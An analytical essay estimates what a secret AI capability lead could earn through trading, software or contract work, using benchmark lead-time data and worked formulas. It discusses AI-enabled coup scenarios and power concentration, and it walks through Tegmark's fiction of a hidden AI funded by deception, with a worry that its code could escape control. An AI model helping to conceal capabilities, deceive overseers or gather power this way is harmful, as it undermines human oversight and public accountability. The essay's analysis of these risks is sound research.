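# How Much Money a Secret AI Lead Could Earn Before Rivals Catch Up

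## What the question asks and how the sum is worked out

A secret lead is an AI capability that one developer has, no rival has matched, and outsiders do not know about. Developers normally make money from a better model by selling access to it. They could instead keep it to themselves and use it to trade, write software for sale, or do paid work for clients. The advantage lasts for the lead window, which runs from when the capability first works inside one developer until a rival matches it. How much could the developer earn in that time, and would the money buy real power in the form of computing hardware, political influence, or physical assets such as factories?

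The lead window differs from the release delay, which is the time between a model first working internally and the public being able to use it. A company might hold a model back for five months but lose its lead after two because a rival has privately caught up. Public leads have mostly been short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median of about seven weeks at the top since early 2024.

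### Why people ask

The question comes from research on how AI might concentrate power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assesses the risk that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It names three things that would raise the risk: an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to capabilities such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A secret lead in any of those fields would be a case of exclusive access.

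Davidson and his co-authors expect access to the most advanced AI to be concentrated in fewer projects and, within each project, in fewer people. Rising costs, faster research or government centralisation could reduce the number of projects at the frontier. Inside a project, executives could demand unrestricted access to models that most employees can no longer use, and could direct more computing power to their own work. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that companies already used models internally months before release, and that no rule required companies to disclose what those models could do.

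In their argument, a front-runner with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors, both of which cost money. In one of their scenarios, a company that has automated its own research raises trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds factories and general-purpose robots, which its chief executive uses to take over the government. Those trillions depend on AI that outperforms top human experts and runs in enormous numbers of copies. A model that is only better than its rivals for a few weeks or months is a much weaker asset, so we can't estimate its earnings from that scenario.

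In both cases, the advantage is relative. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described the benefit to would-be autocrats as controlling powerful AI while denying similarly powerful AI to their opponents. Commercial advantage is much the same, since a forecast that beats the market is worth little once other traders can make it too.

Whether a developer would hide its best model is a separate question. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that a company has good reason to keep a model that speeds up research away from competitors who could use it to catch up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) extends the argument to business strategy and to systems that use detailed user data, which a company would be reluctant to expose externally. In both works, the main benefit of a hidden model is faster research or a stronger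 core business. A developer that reasoned this way would want its chips for research, and a private trading or software venture would have to compete for them.

### A company or a few insiders

How much a secret lead could earn depends heavily on who holds it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three groups that might have access to an internal model: the whole company, selected teams, and a few individuals such as the leadership. The most important factor for earnings is whether the people using the model can also draw on the company's money, staff and chips.

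A whole company already has a lot of money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's October share-sale filing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An extra $100 million would be less than a thousandth of its cash.

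A few insiders acting for themselves might have only a few million dollars of their own and the use of a small share of the chips. Even that share could be a large resource for private individuals, since one per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill would be about $100 million. But they would have no sales force, credit line or brand to sell under, and a profit of $100 million would make them far richer.

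Voting control of a company does not necessarily bring a claim on its profits. Under the voting structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. The share that carries the founders' votes gives them no claim on profits. People in such a position might have great influence over how a company uses a secret lead, but the proceeds would belong to the company, and its board and outside shareholders would be watching.

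### Three routes and one formula

There are three main ways, or routes, to turn the capability into money:

- **Trading:** the holder uses the model to predict prices or find mispriced assets, and buys and sells on its own account.
- **Software sales:** the holder uses the model to build products and sells those products, keeping the model itself private.
- **Contract work:** the holder takes on paid jobs, such as programming or analysis, and has the model do most of the work.

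The same few quantities describe every route. Each has a set-up delay, *d*, before any money arrives. Earnings then begin at a monthly level *m₀* and double every *T* months. They stop growing at the route's capacity, *C*, the most it can absorb or pay per month before returns fall sharply. In trading, capacity depends largely on market impact, the price movement a trader's own orders cause. In software, it depends on how many customers will buy. In contract work, it depends on how much work clients will hand over and how many chips are free to do it.

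In symbols, monthly earnings at time *t* are zero before *d*, and after that

*m(t)* = the smaller of *m₀* × 2^((*t* − *d*)/*T*) and *C*.

The route's total, *E*, is the sum of *m(t)* over the lead window. As long as earnings stay below capacity, a window of length *L* gives

*E* = (*T* / ln 2) × (*m(L)* − *m₀*).

Since 1/ln 2 is about 1.44, the total is roughly 1.44 times the doubling time, multiplied by the rise in monthly earnings. Once a route reaches capacity, each further month adds *C*.

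Starting capital matters most in trading, where it sets *m₀*. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could make 10% a month. Insiders with $10 million would earn $1 million in the first month. If they reinvested everything, their monthly profit would double about every seven months, and after a year they would be about $21 million ahead. A company that invested $10 billion at the same rate of return would earn $1 billion in the first month and would reach the market's capacity long before the insiders did.

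### A worked example

Take a software product that goes on sale one month into the lead window. It starts at $100 million in annualised revenue, meaning that the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve come to $100 million, and it doubles every two months. This is how it looks at two-month intervals:

| Months since the lead began | Annualised revenue | Monthly rate of sales | Total sales so far |
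|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $8.3 million | $0 |
| 3 | $200 million | $16.7 million | $24 million |
| 5 | $400 million | $33.3 million | $72 million |
| 7 | $800 million | $66.7 million | $168 million |

At month seven, the business is bringing in revenue at a rate of $800 million a year. It has taken in about $168 million so far, more than half of it in the last two months.

With this kind of growth, most of the money comes at the end, so small changes in timing have large effects. If the product had taken two months to launch instead of one, sales by month seven would have been about $112 million, a third less. If sales had doubled every three months instead of every two, the total would have been about $108 million. If a rival had caught up after seven weeks, the seller would have earned less than $6 million.

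The ceiling matters more in long windows. Without one, the same product would have sold about $1.06 billion by the end of month twelve. If its market stopped growing once it reached $800 million a year, the product would have sold about $500 million. For any window, the hard part is choosing realistic values for the delay, the starting level, the doubling time and the ceiling. Trading firms' profits and young companies' sales are the best available guide.

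### Annualised revenue and cash

AI companies usually report their growth as annualised revenue, or run rate, though they calculate it in different ways. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Any such method gives roughly a year's revenue if sales are steady, but if they double every few months, the figure is several times larger than what customers have paid so far.

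Anthropic's growth shows how far a run rate can exceed actual sales. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Its actual sales were $4.73 billion in the first quarter and just over $11.5 billion in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The second quarter's sales equal only about $46 billion a year, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* notes. With about $5 billion added for July, sales over the seven months come to roughly $21 billion, about a third of the $65 billion run rate.

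These figures also allow a rough check on the formula. Growing from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months means doubling about every two and a half months. Steady growth at that rate implies sales of about $16.5 billion over the period, which is a little over a fifth too low. Anthropic grew fastest in the spring and had already reached $47 billion by May, so it spent more of the period at a high level than steady doubling implies. The error is tolerable here because the length of a secret lead is much more uncertain.

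Business customers often pay weeks after they receive an invoice, so some of the money from sales made during a seven-week lead might not arrive until the lead is over.

### What to subtract

The next step is to subtract costs, which can use up nearly all the revenue. Kwok's *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story* reports that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating profit of $559 million, or about 5% of revenue. That profit is calculated after the cost of training new models but before share-based pay.

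The closest real case for this sum is GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model for about four months from August 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion over that period. Inference compute, meaning the chips and electricity needed to run trained models, cost about $4 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up most of the remaining $2 billion. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch, and GPT-5 did not earn back even that much before its successor replaced it. Its run was short partly because of competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably passed GPT-5's base model within three months.

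Using a secret lead privately would involve somewhat different costs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, and a private venture would have no free users. The venture's costs should also exclude past research, because the developer will have already spent that money by the time it decides how to use the model.

What does count is the income that the developer gives up. Attributable earnings are the money earned because of the secret lead, beyond what the same people, capital and chips would have earned anyway:

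*A* = *E₁* + *E₂* + *E₃* − *K* − *B*

The three *E* terms are the totals from trading, software and contract work, *K* is the cost of running them, and *B* is the profit the same resources would otherwise have made.

For chips, *B* can be large. In *Revenue per megawatt*, Tunguz quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that computing capacity costs an AI company roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. If those are yearly figures and the software product in the example needed five megawatts during its six months on sale, the same capacity would have brought in $125 million from ordinary customers at that top rate. Only about $43 million of the $168 million in sales would then be a gain from the secret lead, before subtracting wages and marketing. The deduction for chips would be far smaller if they would otherwise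 have stood idle.

A company that keeps a model secret also gives up the sales and investment it could have gained by releasing it. Sevilla and colleagues note that even an unprofitable model shows progress and helps a developer raise money for the next one, but investors cannot respond to a capability they do not know about. A company like Anthropic has over $100 billion of investors' money at stake, so the lost investment could easily outweigh the profits from a private venture.

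A few insiders working for themselves could get rich even if their venture destroyed value overall. If they used their employer's chips, the employer would lose the money those chips would otherwise have earned from sales, and would probably pay for the electricity too. Attributable earnings subtract those losses, but the insiders wouldn't have to cover them.

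## Measurements of how long a frontier lead lasts

Outsiders cannot observe a secret lead, so any estimate of how long one lasts has to start from public models. Most measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability that the research group Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks.

### From benchmark scores to months

A plain average of benchmark scores would mislead, because some tests are far harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The ECI uses item response theory, a method from exam design in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it carries over to AI. Each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty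 *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI estimates all these values together in a single statistical fit, which brings the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This method can rate a model that wasn't tested on every benchmark, and it reduces the need to set each benchmark's weight by hand. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

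A gap in points can be converted into time by checking when the top score first reached the trailing model's score. From April 2024 the top score rose by about 15 points a year, so a model five points behind the leader was about four months behind. Epoch AI found that the top score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so the same five-point gap would have meant a lag of nearly eight months in 2023.

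### Looking back and looking forward

A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now, and it can be calculated from release dates. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The holder of a secret lead needs the forward-looking gap to estimate how long rivals will lack the new capability. A backward-looking gap is still useful evidence, because it shows how long an earlier capability took to spread.

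The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ a lot. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, scaling01 put its preliminary ECI at 155.5, between two OpenAI models from February and March. That made the backward-looking gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap was the projected time for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched on April 7 with an estimated ECI of 161. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.ai kept to their own trends, they would reach 161 about 8.6 and 8.8 months after that launch, respectively. A trend line through the best Chinese models from all companies gave 11 months.

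The choice of index matters just as much. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to coding and agent tasks. Scaling01 considers the ECI a better measure of general capability but judges Kimi K3 comparable to leading US models at coding. Someone planning to make money from software should therefore expect a shorter lead than the one measured on the ECI.

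### Leads between the top developers

Epoch AI measured leads by counting the days between the release of a model that beat every earlier one and the release of the next model to do so. These are the longest stays at the top, with the successors worked out from release dates:

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
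| o1 (OpenAI) | December 17, 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 12, 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 20, 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 10, 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Seventeen models held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder interprets the shorter leads as a sign of stronger competition, with smaller and more frequent jumps in capability.

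This count can understate how long a developer's lead lasts, because it stops when any better model appears, even one from the same developer. Three of the six stays at the top in the table ended when OpenAI replaced its own model. If we count by developer instead, OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024, and again for 161 days from June 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it.

Those longer spells overstate how long a company has a capability to itself, because a rival can match an older capability without overtaking the newest model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, reached several benchmark levels about 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview became the first model to reach them. OpenAI still had the top model at the time.

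A count closer to the lead window would take each leading model and find the first rival to score as high. Epoch AI's scores and release dates give these examples:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 after 103 days.
- OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed GPT-5.4 Pro after 84 days.
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within a third of a point of GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days.

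The four cases range from about three weeks to three and a half months, and the seven-week median is well inside that range, but four cases are too few for a reliable average.

Some of these margins are tiny. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI by 161 points to 160, but in the scores behind Epoch AI's lead-time study, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in and treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader. Counting only statistically significant increases would lengthen several leads moderately. But a lead too small for the index to detect reliably would probably not earn much.

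### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

The lag between the frontier and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a measure of how long a capability takes to become available to nearly everyone. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index many times. The open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those refits.

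The average gap was four months, up from three in an earlier study that covered January 2023 to October 2025. The gap was six months if the open model had to score higher outright. The average score difference was eight points, or about six and a half months of progress at 15 points a year. The six-month figure is therefore probably closer to how long it takes to fully match a capability.

Both figures may still be too low, because developers can train towards the kinds of questions in public tests. One way to check is to measure the time between the first closed model reaching a given score on a benchmark and the first open model reaching it. Across 17 benchmarks, this method put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The gap on private tests may be somewhat too large, since the people running them often use outside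 hosting services to keep the questions secret, and some of those services may run open models badly.

Estimates differ on whether the gap is growing. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was smallest around January 2025 and has widened since. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models are catching up faster than before. It divided recent history into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed models of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, they took 8.5 months. In the agent era that followed, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

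This method measures how long the first breakthrough of an era stays exclusive and does not account for how far the frontier has moved since, so it is quite relevant to a secret lead based on one new technique. However, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. Paying customers might also stay with the better product for a while after a rival catches up on benchmarks.

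Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month lag was for GPT-4, which a Chinese model first surpassed in May 2024. Kimi K3's backward-looking gap of about five months is towards the lower end of this range.

A lead ends as soon as any one rival has the capability. As long as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain close together, the lead of any one of them is likely to be shorter than the lags of open and Chinese models. Those lags are a better guide to how long a lead would last if one developer moved well ahead of its nearest rivals and only the developers of open and Chinese models were left to catch up.

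### How long developers hold models back

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. The essay predicts longer secrecy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, because its developers would fear a public backlash, being shut down, and competitors racing harder to catch up.

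The documented cases mostly fit the lower part of that range. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days (about seven months) before its release. Epoch AI lists December 20, 2024 as the publication date for OpenAI's o3, but users could not get it until April 16, 2025, nearly four months later. Competitors knew about o3 throughout that delay.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a more recent example. Employees had access from February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic documentation cited by scaling01, though their version may have been slightly different from the one Anthropic later launched. Selected users got access through Project Glasswing on April 7, six weeks after employees. The general public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos, on June 9, 15 weeks after employees got Mythos Preview.

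An unreleased model may not be far ahead of public ones. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, included some unreleased Anthropic models in a graph of the company's progress. Forum commentator dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, read the graph as showing that two of these models differed from public models with the same dates by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the index. At the recent rate of improvement, that is about three weeks of progress.

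### Why release delay cannot simply be added

It is tempting to take a public lead of seven weeks, add a release delay of four months, and conclude that the developer was nearly six months ahead. But rivals hold back models too, which shortens the window:

*lead window* = *public lead* + *own release delay* − *rival's release delay*

If both developers wait four months before release, the delays cancel out and the window is the same seven weeks. If the rival waits only one month, the window is about four and a half months. If the rival waits six months, it had the capability first, so the apparent leader never had a secret lead.

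Something like this may have happened in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro topped the public index on March 5 with a score of about 158. By then, Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview for nine days, and scaling01 estimates that the launched version would score 161. OpenAI may have had a better model internally too, since it released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later.

The formula gives a wide range for GPT-4, which had a public lead of 352 days and a release delay of 218 days. OpenAI's real lead was about 19 months if Anthropic finished Claude 3 Opus just before releasing it, but just under 12 months if Anthropic also held its model back for 218 days.

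Keeping a model private could also slow rivals down. Once a model is public, competitors can study what it does, work out the key advances and train their own systems on its outputs (distillation). Cloutier and colleagues describe this as the usual way other developers close the gap, and scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies. Rivals can't copy a hidden model this way, so they might take longer to catch up than the lags between public releases indicate. The effect on other top developers is probably smaller, since they are likely already working on similar ideas.

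### Whether faster research could lengthen a lead

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a developer with a better model might improve faster and pull further ahead. Whether this lengthens the lead depends on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose a leader is three points ahead on the ECI and both developers gain 15 points a year. The follower needs 2.4 months to reach the leader's current level. If both double their speed, the follower needs 1.2 months. If only the leader doubles its speed, it will be 10.5 points ahead after six months, and the follower will need another 8.4 months to reach the level the leader had at that point.

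There is good evidence that progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Their graph also shows one unreleased internal model, which they left out of the fit.

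According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a separate METR report on Anthropic found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to three times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

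This evidence doesn't show that one developer is increasing its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sped up, and if they continue at a similar pace, whichever is behind will close a given gap in points sooner. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so its figures can't be compared directly with a rival's results on different text.

Other explanations involve one-off gains that rivals could repeat. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used computing power it already had. If so, the steep fall in loss would mostly be catching up.

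*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which let it dominate the frontier for a time. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and it caught up. If both changes came from the same training method, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of an advance that OpenAI already had. This is perhaps the best recent evidence that a difference in the rate of progress can last for many months, but it also shows that such a difference can disappear.

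Loss is an imperfect guide to usable ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer could therefore have a large lead that does not show up in its loss figures.

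The reverse is also possible. In a December 5 research note, METR says that OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while the ECI did not, according to Techkoll's AI-written article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. So a sevenfold change in the loss trend does not justify multiplying the lead window by seven.

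A lead would keep growing only if the gains from AI-assisted research compounded faster at the leading developer than at its rivals. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. A twofold speed-up has already happened without being limited by computing power for experiments, but he finds it plausible that this limit will appear later. Since rivals also have large computing budgets and AI researchers, a small lead need not become a large one.

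A wide lead on an index might be worth less in practice than it suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of tasks that OpenAI's and Google's models could complete 80% of the time, comparing estimates based on the ECI with the companies' internal data. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If real work is that much harder than benchmarks, a few extra points on an index may not bring in much more income.

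Cooperation between developers could shorten leads or make them harder to hide. OpenAI published its loss figures as part of a proposal for common limits, which each developer would cross only once it could monitor its models well enough. A leader that stopped at such a limit would give others time to catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

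### Four windows for the estimates

The later estimates use windows of seven weeks, four months, seven months and twelve months. These windows include any time spent setting up a business or trading operation.

The median stay at the top since early 2024 is seven weeks. This is a reasonable starting assumption for how long a lead in general ability over the other top developers would last, provided they hold their own models back for about as long. In recent cases, one top developer took between 23 and 103 days to match another, which also supports this assumption.

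A four-month window would need a somewhat better model or a slower rival. Google took nearly that long to pass GPT-5, and DeepSeek took slightly longer to match o1-preview on several benchmarks. Open-weight models also lagged by four months on average in early 2026 under the more lenient test. A seven-week public lead would become a four-month window if the leader held its model back for about ten weeks longer than its rival did.

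Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. A US developer would have a lead that long only if the other leading US companies missed the advance or could not reproduce it quickly. OpenAI came close when it was on top for 194 days from September 2024, but it needed two successive models to stay there, and DeepSeek had matched part of the original advance well before that period ended.

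GPT-4 is the only model since March 2023 to have led for close to twelve months, and it did so when it had fewer competitors. A year-long lead is therefore unlikely, but it belongs in the estimates because AI-driven research could put one developer far ahead if its rivals didn't speed up too. The private model would probably improve a great deal during that year, so it could earn much more in the last month than in the first.

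## Scenarios and arguments about earning money with a secret AI

There are few published figures for what a hidden AI could earn. The most detailed come from fiction, physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 story of the Omega Team, which appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a small group inside an AI company builds Prometheus, a system designed to be extraordinarily good at programming other AI systems. The group hides it from governments, the public and most of their colleagues, and then has to make money without asking the company's finance chief for cash.

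### From $1 million a day to $100 million

The team starts Prometheus on a Friday morning, and Prometheus repeatedly redesigns itself. By nightfall it is good enough to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where clients pay people for small tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Prometheus can do about half the types of task on offer. It writes a separate program for each, and the team runs these programs on computers rented from Amazon. Each dollar of computing brings in more than two dollars in fees. Clients pay after about eight hours and the team spends the proceeds on more computing, so its money doubles every eight hours, a return of 9% an hour.

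Tegmark doesn't say how much money the team starts with, but about $15,000 would be enough. Between Friday evening and Sunday morning, it would double four and a half times, to roughly $340,000. Turning that over three times a day would yield $1 million a day in profit. Growth stops there in the story because the team is running out of tasks and earning more would attract attention.

The team then looks for a better investment. It expects to beat other investors on the stock market, but new regulations have limited its options, and it doubts that trading would pay nearly as well as selling its own products. Computer games look far more promising. *Skyrim* brought in more than $400 million in its first week in 2011, and the team thinks Prometheus could make something as addictive in a day with $1 million of computing. If that game sold $250 million in a week, the investment would have doubled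 eight times in eight days, a return of about 3% an hour. The team hopes to reach $10 billion before long by making more games every day.

The team drops the plan to make computer games because a game needs full access to the player's computer, and the team can't be sure what code written by Prometheus would do there. The code might spread itself online and escape the team's control. The team rules out most other software for the same reason.

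Films carry no such risk, so the team sets up an animation company. Its website opens a week after Prometheus starts work. The first episodes are free, and later ones cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of opening. The company overtakes Netflix after two months and takes in more than $100 million a day after three.

A tenfold rise in two months means doubling about every 18 days. If growth held steady at that pace, sales would total about $2.5 billion over the three months, although annualised revenue would be more than $36 billion by the end. If a rival had matched Prometheus after seven weeks, the team would have had roughly $330 million in film sales and less than $50 million from MTurk by then.

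### What the story depends on

A scenario like this can show which conditions a plan needs and in what order. Its author decides what the AI can do and how customers respond, so it can't show how likely those conditions are or how large the profits would be. Several of Tegmark's assumptions can be checked against real records, though.

The early growth depends on clients paying within hours. If they took 30 days, the team's money would double only once in seven weeks, from $15,000 to $30,000. Reaching $340,000 would take about four and a half months. The payment terms and cash-flow statements of contract-work firms would show which pace is more realistic.

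Demand must also be very large. To make $1 million a day by doubling its money, the team must collect about $2 million a day in fees. Tegmark describes tens of thousands of people working on MTurk, and if there were 50,000, those fees would equal $40 a day per worker. Prometheus might therefore have to take over much of the site's paid work. At 49 cents an episode, the film company needs about 20 million paid viewings a day after one month and 200 million after three. Sales histories of the fastest-growing companies show how quickly customers have adopted new products, although films and business software may spread at different speeds.

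The profit margin depends on clients not having similar technology. Public AI models can now transcribe audio and classify images cheaply, so a client has little reason to pay a middleman twice the cost of the computing. A secret model would need to do work that public models can't. Tests of AI agents on paid jobs can help identify such work.

In the story, the team keeps its AI secret for months by using false identities, a cover story and a disinformation campaign. The secret holds even as the film company becomes famous and people begin to suspect that it has a powerful AI. In reality, every new employee, supplier and tax filing would increase the risk of discovery, and deceiving clients could lead to frozen payments or fraud charges. Whistleblower cases and regulators' investigations show how long comparable deceptions lasted before someone exposed them, but they leave out deceptions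 that nobody discovered.

Finally, no rival in the story builds anything like Prometheus. This is more plausible there than in the current market, because Prometheus goes from slightly worse than its makers at programming AI to far better within hours. Most recent leads between top developers in the real market would have ended before the film company reached $100 million a day.

### Mollick's case for financial markets

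Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, is much more optimistic about trading. In a social media post from March, quoted in gentic.news' AI-written article *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he argues that financial markets are, almost by definition, the easiest place to make money fast with a superhuman AI. He concludes that the first lab to develop one would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as it could. He writes that this "beats charging for API access", meaning charging customers to connect their own software to the model. Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* summarises the post in the same way.

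The argument is somewhat convincing because a trader needs no product, customers or sales staff, and can turn a correct forecast into cash within days or even minutes. Secrecy also protects the profit. The article on gentic.news adds that announcing the AI would invite regulators' scrutiny and attempts to copy it. The first outward sign of a secret AI might be a fund that kept beating the market, which would be hard to distinguish from skill or luck.

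This is consistent with Tegmark's story, in which the Omega Team rejects trading because it has a small stake and can earn a much higher rate of return elsewhere. A company with billions to invest couldn't put that much into a task marketplace, and might accept a lower rate in a market big enough to take the money.

But Mollick assumes a superhuman AI, which is much more than a typical secret lead would provide. Such an AI might find profitable trades that nobody else can see, while a model seven weeks ahead of its rivals might predict prices only slightly better than trading firms already do with their own models, data and fast connections. If a superhuman AI could make money by definition, that still wouldn't establish how much, because even a perfect forecaster can earn only what other traders stand to lose or miss out on.

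### How much money markets can absorb

The main objection to Mollick's argument is market impact. Suppose a share trades at $50 and the model correctly predicts that it will be worth $55 after an announcement. Suppose also that every million shares the holder buys pushes the price up by $1. After buying *n* million shares, the holder has paid an average of $50 + *n*/2, so the profit in millions of dollars is

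*n* × (5 − *n*/2).

One million shares cost $50.5 million and earn $4.5 million, a return of about 9%. Five million cost $262.5 million and earn $12.5 million, a return of less than 5%. Even a trader with $10 billion couldn't earn more than that from this forecast, because any further shares would cost more than $55.

A capable AI could run many copies at once to search more of the market for such opportunities. At $12.5 million each, it would need 80 a month to make $1 billion a month. Whether it could find that many depends on how often prices are wrong by enough to matter, and on whether the holder can get the necessary data. Other traders who kept losing money to one buyer would also offer worse prices or trade less.

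For insiders with a small stake, this limit might not matter for some time. Suppose they could make 2% every trading day, which would be extraordinary. A stake of $10 million would double in seven weeks and reach about $1.5 billion in a year of 252 trading days, if market impact didn't slow the growth first.

### Whether selling the model pays more

Mollick's comparison with API access also depends on how much customers would pay. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*, people and businesses already spend almost $10 billion a month on Claude and GPT models. Trading profits would have to be enormous to replace that income.

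A company that kept its newest model secret wouldn't have to give up all its sales revenue, because it could trade with that model and keep selling the previous one. Secrecy would then cost it the extra sales it would have made by releasing the new model, minus the extra cost of serving those customers. If a company selling $5 billion a month could raise its sales by 20% with the new model, secrecy would cost it $1 billion a month in revenue. It would cost much less if customers were mostly content with the older model.

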